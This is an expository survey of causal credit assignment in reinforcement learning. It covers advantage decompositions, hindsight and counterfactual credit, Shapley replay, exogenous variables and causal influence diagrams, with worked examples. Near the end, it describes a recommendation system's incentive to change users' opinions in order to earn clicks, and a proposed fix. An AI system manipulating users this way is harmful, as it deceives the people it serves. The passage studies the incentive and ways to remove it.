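The simplest test in Dichotomy of Control has two slot machines. The better one pays with probability 1 − *p* and the worse one with probability *p*, but the player in the recorded data chose the better one with probability only *p*. With *p* = 0.1, wins on each machine make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all recorded plays, so half of the wins come from each. A policy conditioned on winning therefore picks each machine half the time and wins 50% of its plays, whereas always picking the better machine would win 90%. The paper's method came close to the best possible result for every *p* tested, from 0.1 to 0.5.

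Yang and colleagues also used FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent often slips sideways. When the records came from a fairly good player, the Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. With 70% randomness in the records, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. On simulated robots with added noise, Dichotomy of Control generally did better than the Decision Transformer, with larger gains on harder tasks such as the humanoid. The researchers did not run the gambling task, Connect Four or 2048, so their results don't show whether Dichotomy of Control is better than the method tested on those tasks. They also acknowledge that their method can't yet combine the good parts of several mediocre episodes, which methods based on Q can do.

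### Retraining on successful episodes

More recent work changes the data instead of the target. Douglas and colleagues point out that a return depends on the demonstrators' later choices and on luck. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next. A player who starts with a diamond wins if the other two choices are also diamonds and loses otherwise.

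If the recorded players chose at random, 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of all games were wins that started with a diamond, and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 were wins that started with a heart. A policy conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does, it always continues with diamonds and wins. It starts with a diamond less often than a heart because of mistakes the recorded players would have made later, even though the policy would not make them itself. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

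The remedy is to let the policy play and retrain it on the games it wins. After the first round, the policy starts a third of its games with a diamond and wins all of them. It starts the other two-thirds with a heart and wins half of them. The wins are split equally between the two openings, so the retrained policy starts with a diamond half the time. Further rounds raise this to 2/3 and then to 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges to an optimal policy if the agent sees the full state, the only reward is a success or failure at the end, and the original policy sometimes tries every action. The same process removes the effect of luck, because each round favours actions that win more often.

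In noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, a small transformer conditioned on winning scored 0.71 when it moved first, with a draw counted as half a win. Two rounds of retraining raised this to 0.83. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all the games used for retraining.

Retraining gives up the main advantage of learning from records, that the agent can learn before it has to act. Whether retraining works also depends on what counts as a success. Suppose the choice is again between a 1% chance of 100 and a sure 10, and the policy trains only on episodes that earned 100. Every one of those episodes contains the gamble, so retraining will never lead the policy to take the 10.

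## Credit for an action when luck also moves the reward

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to the return. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) introduces it with a story about two people who each buy a lottery ticket and choose their favourite numbers. One of them wins a million dollars. The winner's choice led to the prize, but any other numbers had the same chance of winning.

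Suppose one lottery ticket in two million wins $1 million. The expected return is then 50 cents, whatever the numbers. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, makes an action more likely in proportion to how far the return exceeded its expected value, and less likely if the return fell short. The winning ticket's return exceeds the expected value by $999,999.50, so the method strongly favours its numbers. Each losing ticket falls short by only 50 cents, so its numbers become only slightly less likely. These changes cancel out over many millions of tickets, but with any realistic amount of data, the method favours the winning numbers even though they are no more likely than others to win again.

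### The advantage as a causal effect

To say what difference an action made, one has to compare it with something. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, compare it with what normally happens in the same state. They define the effect of action *a* on a quantity X as

E[X | s, a] − E[X | s]

where the second average covers all the actions the policy might take. If X is the return, the first term is Q(s, a) and the second is V(s), so the effect is the advantage. For any choice of lottery numbers, it is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

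The definition contains no do(a), because Pan and colleagues assume the agent sees the full state and there are no confounders. Without these assumptions, the subtraction can give the wrong effect for an action. In the hockey coach's records, a shot from close range appears to add 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to the chance of scoring, although ordering everybody to shoot would add nothing.

The advantage also leaves out later rewards that the action doesn't influence. Suppose an agent passes through ten states in a fixed order, and in each one "up" gives a reward of 1 and "down" gives 0. If the policy picks "up" half the time, Q(up) in the first state is 1 + 9 × 1/2 = 5.5. If the policy learns to always go up in the other nine states, Q(up) rises to 10, but the advantage of "up" in the first state stays at 1/2, because the action's effect hasn't changed. Pan and colleagues tracked both quantities while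 training an agent on a simplified version of the game Breakout, and the advantage changed less between updates. They expect the advantage to be less stable where each action leads to a completely different future.

### Skill and luck in one episode

Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as the moves of an imaginary second player, "nature". After the agent acts, nature picks the next state according to the environment's probabilities. The agent's advantage at step *t* is

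Aₜ = rₜ + γE[V(s′) | sₜ, aₜ] − V(sₜ)

Nature's advantage is how much better the actual next state is than the average one:

Bₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(s′) | sₜ, aₜ]

If we add γBₜ to Aₜ, the expectations cancel:

Aₜ + γBₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Now multiply by γᵗ and add up all the steps. Each state's value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except the first, so

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ(Aₜ + γBₜ)

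The return is the value of the starting state, plus the effects of the agent's actions (skill), plus the effects of nature's moves (luck).

We can check this with the hockey example. A healthy player close to the goal can't tell how the goalie is feeling, and the policy is always to shoot. This time the player passes, the team keeps the puck, and the player then shoots and scores. The formula assumes that the state and action determine the reward, so we treat the goal as part of the next state and give it a value of 1. We don't discount future rewards.

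| Event | Whose move | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is healthy and close | Starting value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Player passes | Agent | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Team keeps the puck | Nature | +1/4 | 1/2 |
| Player shoots | Agent | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shot goes in | Nature | +1/2 | 1 |

The total is 1, the return of this episode. If the team had lost the puck, nature's move would have contributed −1/4 and the total would have been 0. The shot gets no credit because the policy always shoots. "Skill" here means doing better than one's own usual choice, so a player who always follows the best policy gets no credit for skill.

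### Learning the decomposition from another policy's episodes

The formula for G holds for every episode, whoever chose the actions. Off-policy Direct Advantage Estimation, the method in *Skill or Luck?*, therefore looks for functions Â, B̂ and V̂ that make the two sides agree across recorded stretches of play. It minimises the average of

[Σ γᵗ(rₜ − Âₜ − γB̂ₜ) + γⁿ⁺¹V̂(sₙ₊₁) − V̂(s₀)]²

with the sum running from step 0 to step *n*. There are two constraints. In each state, Â must average to zero over the actions of the policy being evaluated, and after each action, B̂ must average to zero over the possible next states. The behaviour policy's probabilities appear nowhere, so the method avoids the long products of ratios that cause trouble in other off-policy estimates. Pan and Schölkopf prove that the solution is unique if the records cover every possible transition. The proof doesn't cover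 hidden confounders, which would make nature's moves in the records differ from those the learner will meet.

The original Direct Advantage Estimation (DAE) has no B̂, which can bias its estimates when another policy produced the data. Pan and Schölkopf give an example in which half of the episodes end immediately. In the other half, the agent chooses between "up", worth 1, and "down", worth 0, so a policy that always goes up is worth 1/2. If the data come from a policy that chooses at random, 1/2 of the episodes end early, 1/4 contain "up" and 1/4 contain "down". DAE can fit the "down" episodes by adjusting that action's advantage, so its estimate of the always-up policy's value is the average over the remaining episodes, (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. With B̂, the method can attribute the early endings to bad luck and give the correct value of 1/2.

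The experiments used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, and the agents learned from a replay buffer. The uncorrected method leaves out both Â and B̂, and tree backup is an established off-policy method. The table gives average scores over 20 runs, with stretches of 32 steps.

| Game | Random transitions | Uncorrected | DAE | Off-policy DAE | Tree backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Yes | 2 | 215 | 269 | 39 |
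| Freeway | Yes | 8 | 59 | 63 | 5 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 4 | 822 | 1,225 | 266 |
| Breakout | No | 3,179 | 8,120 | 7,372 | 10,140 |
| Space Invaders | No | 308 | 12,560 | 14,970 | 17,374 |

Correcting for the agent's actions made a large difference in every game. Correcting for luck as well helped in the three random games, though with stretches of 8 steps the gain in Asterix was within the variation between runs. It didn't help in Breakout, as expected in a game without random transitions. It did help in Space Invaders, which has no random transitions either. Pan and Schölkopf attribute this to the hidden parts of the game's state, which make it look random to the agent. They also suggest that agents for the full Atari games often do well without any correction because each action lasts a fraction of a second and has an advantage close to zero.

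Correcting for luck raised the training time from about 2 hours to about 15 hours. The transition probabilities are unknown, so a second network has to learn them by sorting the environment's transitions into 16 types.

### Credit in hindsight

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, ask how likely it is that the agent took an action, given what happened later. Let h(a | s, y) be the probability that the agent took *a* in *s*, given that it later reached *y*. By Bayes' rule,

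h(a | s, y) ÷ π(a | s) = P(y | s, a) ÷ P(y | s)

A ratio of 1 means the action did not change the chance of reaching *y*. Multiplying each later reward by its ratio and averaging over episodes gives the part of Q(s, a) that comes from later rewards. This works even for actions the agent didn't take in those episodes, so a single success can update the estimate for every action.

In the lottery, if *y* is simply "the ticket won", every choice of numbers is as likely as before and the ratio is 1. If *y* also includes the numbers drawn, only one choice could have won, and with two million equally likely choices, its ratio is two million. Both calculations give the same average, 50 cents, but the credit in a single episode depends on how much of the outcome *y* includes.

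An action can also get unearned credit because of a hidden common cause. In the coach's records, everyone who scored from close range had shot, while only half of the players there shot, so the ratio for shooting is 2. Multiplying the overall scoring rate of 1/4 by 2 gives 1/2, the same overestimate the coach made. More data would not correct this error, though it would correct the one about the lottery numbers. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also counts return-conditioned policies as a form of hindsight credit, and these give credit to lucky gambles for a related reason.

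Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their method on three small tasks. In one, the first choice determined the final reward, but the agent received many random rewards in between. Conditioning on the final state was the most robust to this noise. Conditioning on the return was no better than an ordinary policy gradient, because the return included these random rewards.

Researchers now apply the idea to language models on tasks that take many steps and are marked as a success or failure only at the end. *GraphHCA* (2026) shows that if each action has a fixed result, the ratio for success is the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. An action that raises the chance from 20% to 40% therefore has a ratio of 2. Other methods use the model itself to estimate the ratio. One of these, HCAPO, is described in *TreeHCA* (2026). It shows the model the successful outcome and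 uses the model to re-estimate the probability of its earlier actions.

### A baseline that knows about the luck

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who is learning football and joins a game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Alice expected even odds, so REINFORCE compares the win with an expected return of 0 and reinforces everything she did, including her mistakes. Suppose teams with a player like Megan win 90% of their games. Their expected return is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and if Alice uses this as her baseline, the credit for each of her actions falls from 1 to 0.2.

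Alice can use Megan's ability in this way because Alice's play didn't affect it. Counterfactual credit assignment trains a network to summarise the rest of the episode in a variable Φ that helps to predict the return. Another network predicts the agent's action from Φ, and training removes from Φ the information that helps this prediction. If Φ is independent of the action given the state, using G − V(s, Φ) as the credit gives the same average policy gradient as using G − V(s), and the credit's variance is no higher.

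If Φ contains information about the action, the method attributes what the agent achieved to luck. Mesnard and colleagues saw this in a simple bandit task with very little noise in the reward, where their method did worse than an ordinary policy gradient. With more noise, the ordinary method did much worse than before, while the performance of theirs hardly changed.

In a harder task, the agent could pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in the next, and use the key to open a door for a reward of 1. Each apple was worth 1 in some episodes and 10 in others, which largely hid the effect of the key. A standard method needed about three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time. Counterfactual credit assignment reached that rate much faster and did better than both versions of hindsight credit assignment. When the apples always had the same value, the standard method solved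 the task too.

Mesnard and colleagues prove that Q(s, Φ, a) equals a counterfactual, the return that *a* would have brought in the circumstances described by Φ. The proof assumes that Φ is independent of the action and that the causal model is faithful, meaning that variables look independent in the data only if the causal graph makes them so. The slot machine with two levers shows why faithfulness matters. Winning is independent of the lever whether both levers win on heads or they win on opposite sides of the coin, so Φ could simply be whether the gambler won. After a win with the left lever, the method would predict that the right lever would have won too, which is correct only in the first design. Faithfulness rules out the second design, but the gambler can't tell from the records which design the machine has.

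### Replaying an episode with some actions replaced

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, go further and replay individual episodes. They set four requirements for credit:

- An action that did not cause the outcome gets none (causal admissibility).
- An action that did cause it gets some (causal power).
- An action gets more credit if the alternatives to it were more probable under a chosen baseline policy, and less if that policy would probably have taken it anyway (causal normality).
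- With the same baseline, a larger effect earns more credit (causal effect scaling).

To measure the joint contribution of a set of actions, the method replays the episode from its first state in a simulator. At each step in the set, the baseline policy chooses a new action. At other steps, the replay reuses the recorded action if the state still matches the record, and otherwise the current policy chooses. Whenever the state and action both match the record, the replay reuses the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise, the simulator draws new ones. The contribution of the set is the recorded return minus the return of the replay.

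The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the total among the individual actions. Each action's share is the change in contribution when that action is replaced, averaged over every possible order of replacing the actions one at a time.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task called Skill and Luck. The first action selects a branch. The last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0 on the skill branch, while a fair coin determines it on the luck branch. The policy chooses at random and also serves as the baseline.

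Suppose an episode on the skill branch earned 1. If we replace only the first action, the replay stays on the skill branch half the time and earns 1, and otherwise earns 1/2 on average. Its mean return is 3/4, so the contribution is 1/4. Replacing only the last action gives a mean of 1/2 and a contribution of 1/2, and so does replacing both. If we replace the first action first, each action therefore adds 1/4. If we replace the last action first, it adds 1/2 and the first action adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the first action contributes 1/8 and the last 3/8. The table gives the results of this calculation for all four kinds of episode, with the coin tossed on entering the luck branch.

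| Episode | Shapley credit, first action | Shapley credit, last action | Advantage, first action | Advantage, last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, reward 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Skill, reward 0 | −1/8 | −3/8 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Luck, reward 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Luck, reward 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues want the first action to get more credit in a successful skill episode than in a luck episode, and report that only their method achieves this. In the table, choosing skill does get more credit if we average over the coin, since choosing the luck branch then gets 0. But when the coin lands favorably, choosing the luck branch gets 1/4, twice the credit for choosing skill, because counterfactual credit depends on how the choice turned out, including the effect of luck.

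The method doesn't always meet the second requirement either. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if two switches are in the same position. It always sets both up, and the baseline sets both down. Changing either switch alone loses the reward, so both actions matter, but changing both keeps it. Each action adds 1 if it is replaced first and subtracts 1 if it is replaced second, so both get zero credit. The proof doesn't account for positive and negative terms that cancel.

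### Training on the redistributed reward

The learning algorithm, φ-PPO, trains the agent on these credits instead of the environment's rewards. PPO is a widely used policy-gradient method, and φ stands for the Shapley credit. The credits in an episode add up to the episode's return minus the return of a replay in which the baseline chose every action. If the baseline is held fixed, the policy that maximises the total credit therefore also maximises the return.

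The algorithm, however, updates each action using only the credit from that step onward. In the table, switching the last action on the skill branch from wrong to right raises the reward by 1 but raises that action's credit by only 3/4. The other 1/4 goes to the first action, so the last action's update leaves it out. The update still points in the right direction here, but the proof that φ-PPO has the same expected gradient as ordinary training doesn't cover this use of the credits.

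Li and colleagues compared φ-PPO with PPO, REINFORCE and eight credit assignment methods, including hindsight credit assignment, counterfactual credit assignment and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023), which estimates the hindsight ratio more stably. In a 100-step version of Skill and Luck without added noise, several other methods matched or beat φ-PPO. When every reward had noise with a standard deviation of 3, φ-PPO did best, and PPO and REINFORCE failed.

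The second test was a combination lock. To earn a reward of 1, the agent had to make up to 25 correct moves in a row, depending on the lock. At each move, it could instead stop for a little under half that reward. Every method started with one successful episode in its memory. No other method succeeded reliably with 15 moves or more. φ-PPO did, but it failed without a memory that more often replays episodes containing high-credit actions. PPO with this memory but without the credits also failed. φ-PPO did worse on the longest locks, because a replay with random replacements rarely completes the sequence.

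A third task had 100 steps, of which only the first affected the final reward, and noise with a standard deviation of 10. φ-PPO succeeded in every run, REINFORCE in about 58% of runs and PPO in about 5%.

These results come from small artificial tasks, and φ-PPO needs a simulator that can restart from a recorded state. With one replay per episode, it used twice as many simulated steps per episode as its rivals but needed fewer than a quarter as many episodes, so it used fewer simulated steps overall. On the lock it used 16 replays, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it did not use less total simulation than its rivals there. None of the rivals used the simulator to return to a state and try another action, although that would be a natural way for an ordinary method to use the same access.

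The credits also depend on the baseline. In a small grid world, an agent fetched a key, unlocked a door and reached a goal in 13 steps. With a random policy as the baseline, all the steps got similar credit. The steps after the door got almost none when the baseline was a policy that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, because that policy would have taken them anyway.

### What a single episode can settle

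One could object that the advantage already gives an agent what it needs. An agent chooses before it knows how luck will affect the reward, so it should go by an action's average effect, and credit based on one episode could mislead it. Counterfactual credit gives the lottery winner's choice of numbers nearly the whole million, because almost any other numbers would have lost the same draw. The advantage gives that choice no credit, which is a better guide to buying the next ticket.

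This objection is right about what to learn, but a comparison within an episode may still help an agent learn it faster. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the return is 100U + X, where U is a fair coin flip and X is the action, each 0 or 1. Choosing action 1 instead of 0 adds exactly 1 to the return, but the coin gives the return a standard deviation of 50. To estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.5 from separate episodes, an agent would need 20,000 episodes with each action. If it could replay one episode with the same coin flip and the other action, it would see the difference of 1 from that single replay.

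Li and colleagues' own replay rule wouldn't do that unless the coin is recorded as part of the state. The rule draws a new reward whenever the action changes, because it assumes the noise is independent across state-action pairs. They point out that any MDP can be written this way. But it can usually be written in other ways, and the choice changes how much credit an action gets.

For example, suppose again that the hockey player passes, and we ask how much better or worse the attack went than if they had shot. In the original model, the goalie's health stays the same throughout the attack, so a later shot also shows how an immediate one would have turned out. In an alternative model, a new coin flip decides the outcome of each shot. An attack contains at most one shot, so no match data could distinguish the two models.

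| After the pass | Probability | Credit if the goalie's health is fixed | Credit if each shot has a new coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team loses the puck | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Team keeps it and scores | 1/4 | 0 | +1/2 |
| Team keeps it and misses | 1/4 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Average | | −1/4 | −1/4 |

After a goal, the pass either made no difference or deserves half the credit, depending on the noise model. Counterfactual credit is well defined once someone has chosen a noise model, but the records can't justify that choice. Both models give the same average difference between the two outcomes, because that average depends only on how often each outcome occurs. An agent that learns from many episodes can therefore use either model, and the choice affects only how quickly it learns. Deciding whether a particular pass was to blame for a particular result requires evidence about goalies.

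A more general argument is that assigning credit at all requires a model of the alternatives. A learner that predicts sees the right answer after each attempt, but a learner that acts sees only the result of the action it took, not what another action would have done. Even REINFORCE, which learns without predicting anything, relies on comparison with other episodes in which the policy happened to choose differently in a similar situation. It therefore has to meet similar situations many times and assume which rewards could belong to which actions, usually by dividing experience into separate episodes. With only a single episode, the alternative has to come from a simulator or from assumed equations.

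## Variables the agent does not control

The operator of a dam decides how much water to release but can't influence the rain. Rain is an exogenous variable, a part of the state that the agent's actions cannot affect, although it affects the water level and so the reward. Such variables slow learning because they make the reward vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. They can also mislead an agent that predicts reward perfectly, since a variable can predict reward very well without affecting it. More data will eventually average out the noise, but it won't show whether a good predictor is also a cause.

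### Removing the reward that no action can change

*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) describes a program that manages a mobile phone network. The program sets the signal level at which phones may switch to another frequency band, and its reward falls as more users have low bandwidth. The reward depends heavily on how many people are using their phones, so a good setting can look bad if the program tries it during a special event.

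They split the state into an exogenous part *x* and an endogenous part *e*, which the agent's actions can affect. The split is valid if

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) P(e′ | e, x, a)

The next value of *x* depends only on its current value, while the next value of *e* may depend on everything. They also assume that the expected reward is a sum of two parts:

r = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a)

Under these assumptions, the value function of the best policy is also a sum, V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x). The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. With one step left, the agent can only choose the action with the highest r_end, and r_exo is the same whatever it does. Now suppose the claim holds for the steps after this one. Then

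V(e, x) = r_exo(x) + max over *a* of { r_end(e, x, a) + γE[V_exo(x′)] + γE[V_end(e′, x′)] }

The action doesn't affect *x′*, so E[V_exo(x′)] is the same for every action and can move outside the maximum, leaving only the endogenous rewards inside. A policy that is optimal for the endogenous rewards is therefore optimal for the whole problem, and the agent can train without r_exo.

The agent still has to observe *x*, because the best action can depend on it. The rain doesn't depend on how much water the operator releases, but the best release depends on the rain. The assumption about the reward doesn't rule out any reward, because r_end may include *x* and r_exo may be zero. In practice, the usefulness of the formula depends on how much of the reward one can move into r_exo. If a trader's gain is the number of shares held times the change in price, none of it can be moved.

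### When the removal saves data

Dietterich and colleagues also consider a car that learns the quickest way to the office. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes on an empty road and another takes 22, and traffic adds the same delay to both, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes from day to day. The car would need hundreds of trips on each route to measure the difference accurately, but only one on each if it could subtract the traffic delay.

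Subtraction doesn't always help. Let Bₓ be the exogenous part of an episode's return and Bₑ the endogenous part. The variance of the full return is

Var(Bₓ + Bₑ) = Var(Bₓ) + Var(Bₑ) + 2 Cov(Bₓ, Bₑ)

The number of episodes that guarantees a given accuracy, by Chebyshev's inequality, is proportional to the variance. Dietterich and colleagues conclude that removing the exogenous reward lowers this number exactly when

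Var(Bₓ) > −2 Cov(Bₓ, Bₑ)

The condition fails when the exogenous and endogenous rewards offset each other. If rain adds 1 to the exogenous reward and takes 1 from the endogenous reward, the total doesn't depend on the rain, so removing the exogenous reward adds noise from the rain.

Often nobody knows in advance which variables are exogenous. The paper's algorithms look for linear combinations of the state variables whose next values, given their current values, are almost uncorrelated with the action and the rest of the state. A regression then predicts the reward from these combinations, and the agent trains on the part of the reward that the regression does not predict.

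In a simulator built from five days of data from 105 phone-network cells, Q-learning with this correction reached its final performance in 165 steps. Ordinary Q-learning had made 73% of the same improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest. The correction also clearly helped in an artificial system that mixed 15 exogenous and 15 endogenous variables.

In a small system designed to violate the condition, with Var(Bₓ) at 0.235 and −2 Cov(Bₓ, Bₑ) at 0.388, a learner that knew the true split learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning, as the theory predicts. Learners that had to discover the split did no worse than ordinary Q-learning, apparently because they also found some exogenous variation that the researchers hadn't noticed. In both artificial systems, Q-learning would have needed much longer runs to find the best policy, so these results describe only early learning.

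### How much is left to learn

Later work asks how many episodes an agent needs once it can exploit the split. The answer depends on what else the agent knows.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the exogenous variables affect neither the reward nor the endogenous variables, as birds flying overhead don't affect a walker on a forest trail. The state has *d* variables with S values each, and the agent can influence at most *k* of them but doesn't know which. An algorithm that treats every combination as a separate state needs a number of episodes that grows with Sᵈ. The paper's algorithm, ExoRL, needs a number that is polynomial in Sᵏ and the logarithm of *d*. With 100 two-valued variables, of which the agent can influence 3, Sᵈ is about 10³⁰ and Sᵏ is 8.

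ExoRL builds up a set of variables that are certainly endogenous, and stops when policies based on that set can reach every endogenous state about as often as any policy could. It doesn't classify every variable, because an action may influence a variable so weakly that telling it apart from an exogenous one would take an impractical amount of data, or may influence it only in a state that is hard to reach.

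Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, make a different assumption. The exogenous variables matter, but the agent already knows how its actions affect everything else. A trader knows that buying ten shares adds ten to the holding, and only has to learn how prices move. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, K the number of episodes, A the number of actions, and Sₓ and Sₑ the numbers of exogenous and endogenous states. Up to constants and logarithms, the guarantees on total regret are

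ordinary Q-learning: √(H⁵ Sₓ Sₑ A K)

their version: √(H⁵ Sₓ K)

They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor √(Sₓ K). In their trading task, which has 101 possible holdings and 101 actions, the guarantee improves by a factor of √(101 × 101) = 101.

Their algorithm doesn't explore. Prices move the same way whatever the trader does, so every action gives the same information about them. After seeing one price change, the algorithm can calculate what each action would have earned with each possible holding, and it updates its estimates for all of them. This comparison within a single episode was hard to justify when the luck was hidden, but here the agent has observed the luck and knows the equations. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) also bases its results on the fact that the agent can't influence future randomness.

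ExoRL has to explore because it starts without knowing what its actions do. Maran and colleagues' method starts with that knowledge, which matters when interpreting their experiments. In a grid world where a taxi had to avoid random traffic jams, one version of their method converged within a few episodes, while a standard algorithm needed thousands. But the standard algorithm had to learn how the taxi moves, and the traffic had only eight possible states, so much of the gap comes from knowing the controllable part in advance. In the trading task, their method converged within 10 to 100 episodes. PPO eventually reached a similar return, though less steadily.

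An agent may also be unable to see the exogenous variable. A shopkeeper who has sold out knows that demand was at least as high as the stock, but not how high. Wan, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much this increases regret when the exogenous variable is drawn afresh at each step and the other dynamics are known. The best possible regret grows as H√(rK) if the agent sees the variable and as Hr√K if it doesn't, where *r* is at most the number of values the variable can take. An agent that can't see the variable therefore needs about *r* times as many episodes to reach the same average regret per episode.

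Wan and colleagues warn against filtering out exogenous variables by default, since a policy that ignores them may not be optimal. ExoRL can ignore them only because it assumes they are irrelevant.

### The warning lamp

All of these methods help an agent estimate values with less data. But even an exact value function isn't enough to predict what would happen if somebody set one of its variables directly.

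Suppose a machine is faulty with probability 0.2. A warning lamp is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a fault. The reward is 1 if the machine has no fault and 0 if it has one. The four possible cases have these probabilities:

| | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Fault | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Total | 0.74 | 0.26 |

An agent that sees only the lamp will learn that

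V(off) = 0.72 ÷ 0.74 = 0.973

V(on) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 = 0.308

Both values are correct predictions as long as nobody tampers with the lamp. If the lamp comes on and somebody unscrews the bulb, the machine is still in the same condition, so the expected reward is still 0.308. An agent that treated the lamp as its whole state would wrongly value unscrewing the bulb at 0.973, because doing so leads to the state "off".

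The agent can't correct this mistake from its records, because another model fits them equally well. In this rival model, the lamp comes on at random 26% of the time, and its heat can damage the machine. The probability of a fault is 0.18 ÷ 0.26 = 0.692 when the lamp is on and 0.02 ÷ 0.74 = 0.027 when it is off. These numbers reproduce all four entries in the table, so even records that included the fault would not distinguish the models, unless they also showed whether the fault or the light came first. But in the rival model, unscrewing a lit bulb before its heat does damage raises the expected reward to 0.973.

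Manski's bounds show that the records are consistent with a wide range of expected rewards. Suppose we fit every machine with a bulb that never lights. In 74% of cases the lamp would have been off anyway, so the reward doesn't change, and these cases contribute 0.72 to the expected reward. In the other 26%, the reward could be anything from 0 to 1. The expected reward is therefore between 0.72 and 0.98. It is 0.8 if the lamp only indicates faults and 0.973 if it causes them.

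The value of controlling the lamp therefore cannot be identified from these records. Identifying it requires either causal knowledge, such as a wiring diagram, or variation in the lamp that is unrelated to the machine. Bulbs that burn out at random would provide such variation, and about 100 of them would be enough to distinguish 0.8 from 0.973.

### Worth knowing and worth controlling

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with special nodes for an agent's decision and its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to separate two reasons a variable might matter to an agent. A variable has value of information if the agent could get more reward by observing it before deciding. It has value of control if the agent could get more reward by choosing the rule that determines it.

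Suppose an operator chooses whether to run a job on the machine. A run earns 1 if the machine works and −1 if it is faulty, and not running earns 0. Without the lamp, the operator does best to run every job, which earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. With the lamp, the operator runs a job only when the lamp is off, which earns 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 on average. The lamp's value of information is the difference, 0.10.

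| Change | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| None: operator sees the lamp | 0.70 |
| Operator also sees the fault | 0.80 |
| Lamp always right | 0.80 |
| Lamp always off | 0.60 |
| Machine never faulty | 1.00 |

The lamp also has value of control, but only because a better lamp would give the operator better information. The operator does worse with the lamp switched off. Controlling the fault is worth more because it changes the reward directly.

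The graphical test for value of information uses the paths between a variable and the rewards that the decision can affect, following arrows in either direction. A path is blocked if it passes through something the agent already knows, except where two arrows on the path meet head to head. A variable at such a point blocks the path unless the agent knows that variable or one of its effects. This is why two independent coins became linked once the learner knew that at least one had landed heads. If the decision and the agent's other observations block every path, the variable has no value of information.

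*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) applies the test to a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat to get fit. The program sees a step count, which depends on the person's physical activity. It would benefit from knowing the physical activity, which affects fitness directly. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count would be useless, because the only path from it to fitness runs through the step count, which the program already has.

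To test for value of control, one first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the previous test. A variable can have value of control only if a chain of forward arrows still leads from it to the reward. In the operator's diagram, this chain runs from the lamp through the decision to the reward. If the operator could inspect the machine directly, the lamp would add no useful information, so its arrow into the decision would be deleted and it would have no value of control. In the rival model, where the lamp causes faults, the chain from the lamp through the fault to the reward would remain.

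A variable can have value of control even if the agent cannot control it. The dam's operator, for example, would gain from being able to choose the rainfall. Everitt, Carey and colleagues therefore define an instrumental control incentive, which exists when the agent's decision can earn reward through the variable. This requires a chain of forward arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The operator has no such incentive for rainfall, because no decision about the dam affects it. A recommendation system does have one for a user's opinions, because the posts it chooses can change those opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, so that it earns nothing by changing the user's mind.

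The tests use only the diagram, so a positive result shows only that the variable would have value under some choice of probabilities. A lamp that was right 70% of the time would have the same diagram. With that lamp on, a run would still earn (0.24 − 0.14) ÷ (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.26 on average, so the operator would run every job and the lamp would have no value of information. A negative result is conclusive if the diagram is correct. But the lamp and its rival produce the same records despite having different diagrams, so the tests can't replace the causal knowledge needed in the lamp example.

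### Habits that hide a cause

In the lamp example, the misleading correlation comes from how the machine works. An agent can also create one by always acting the same way. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

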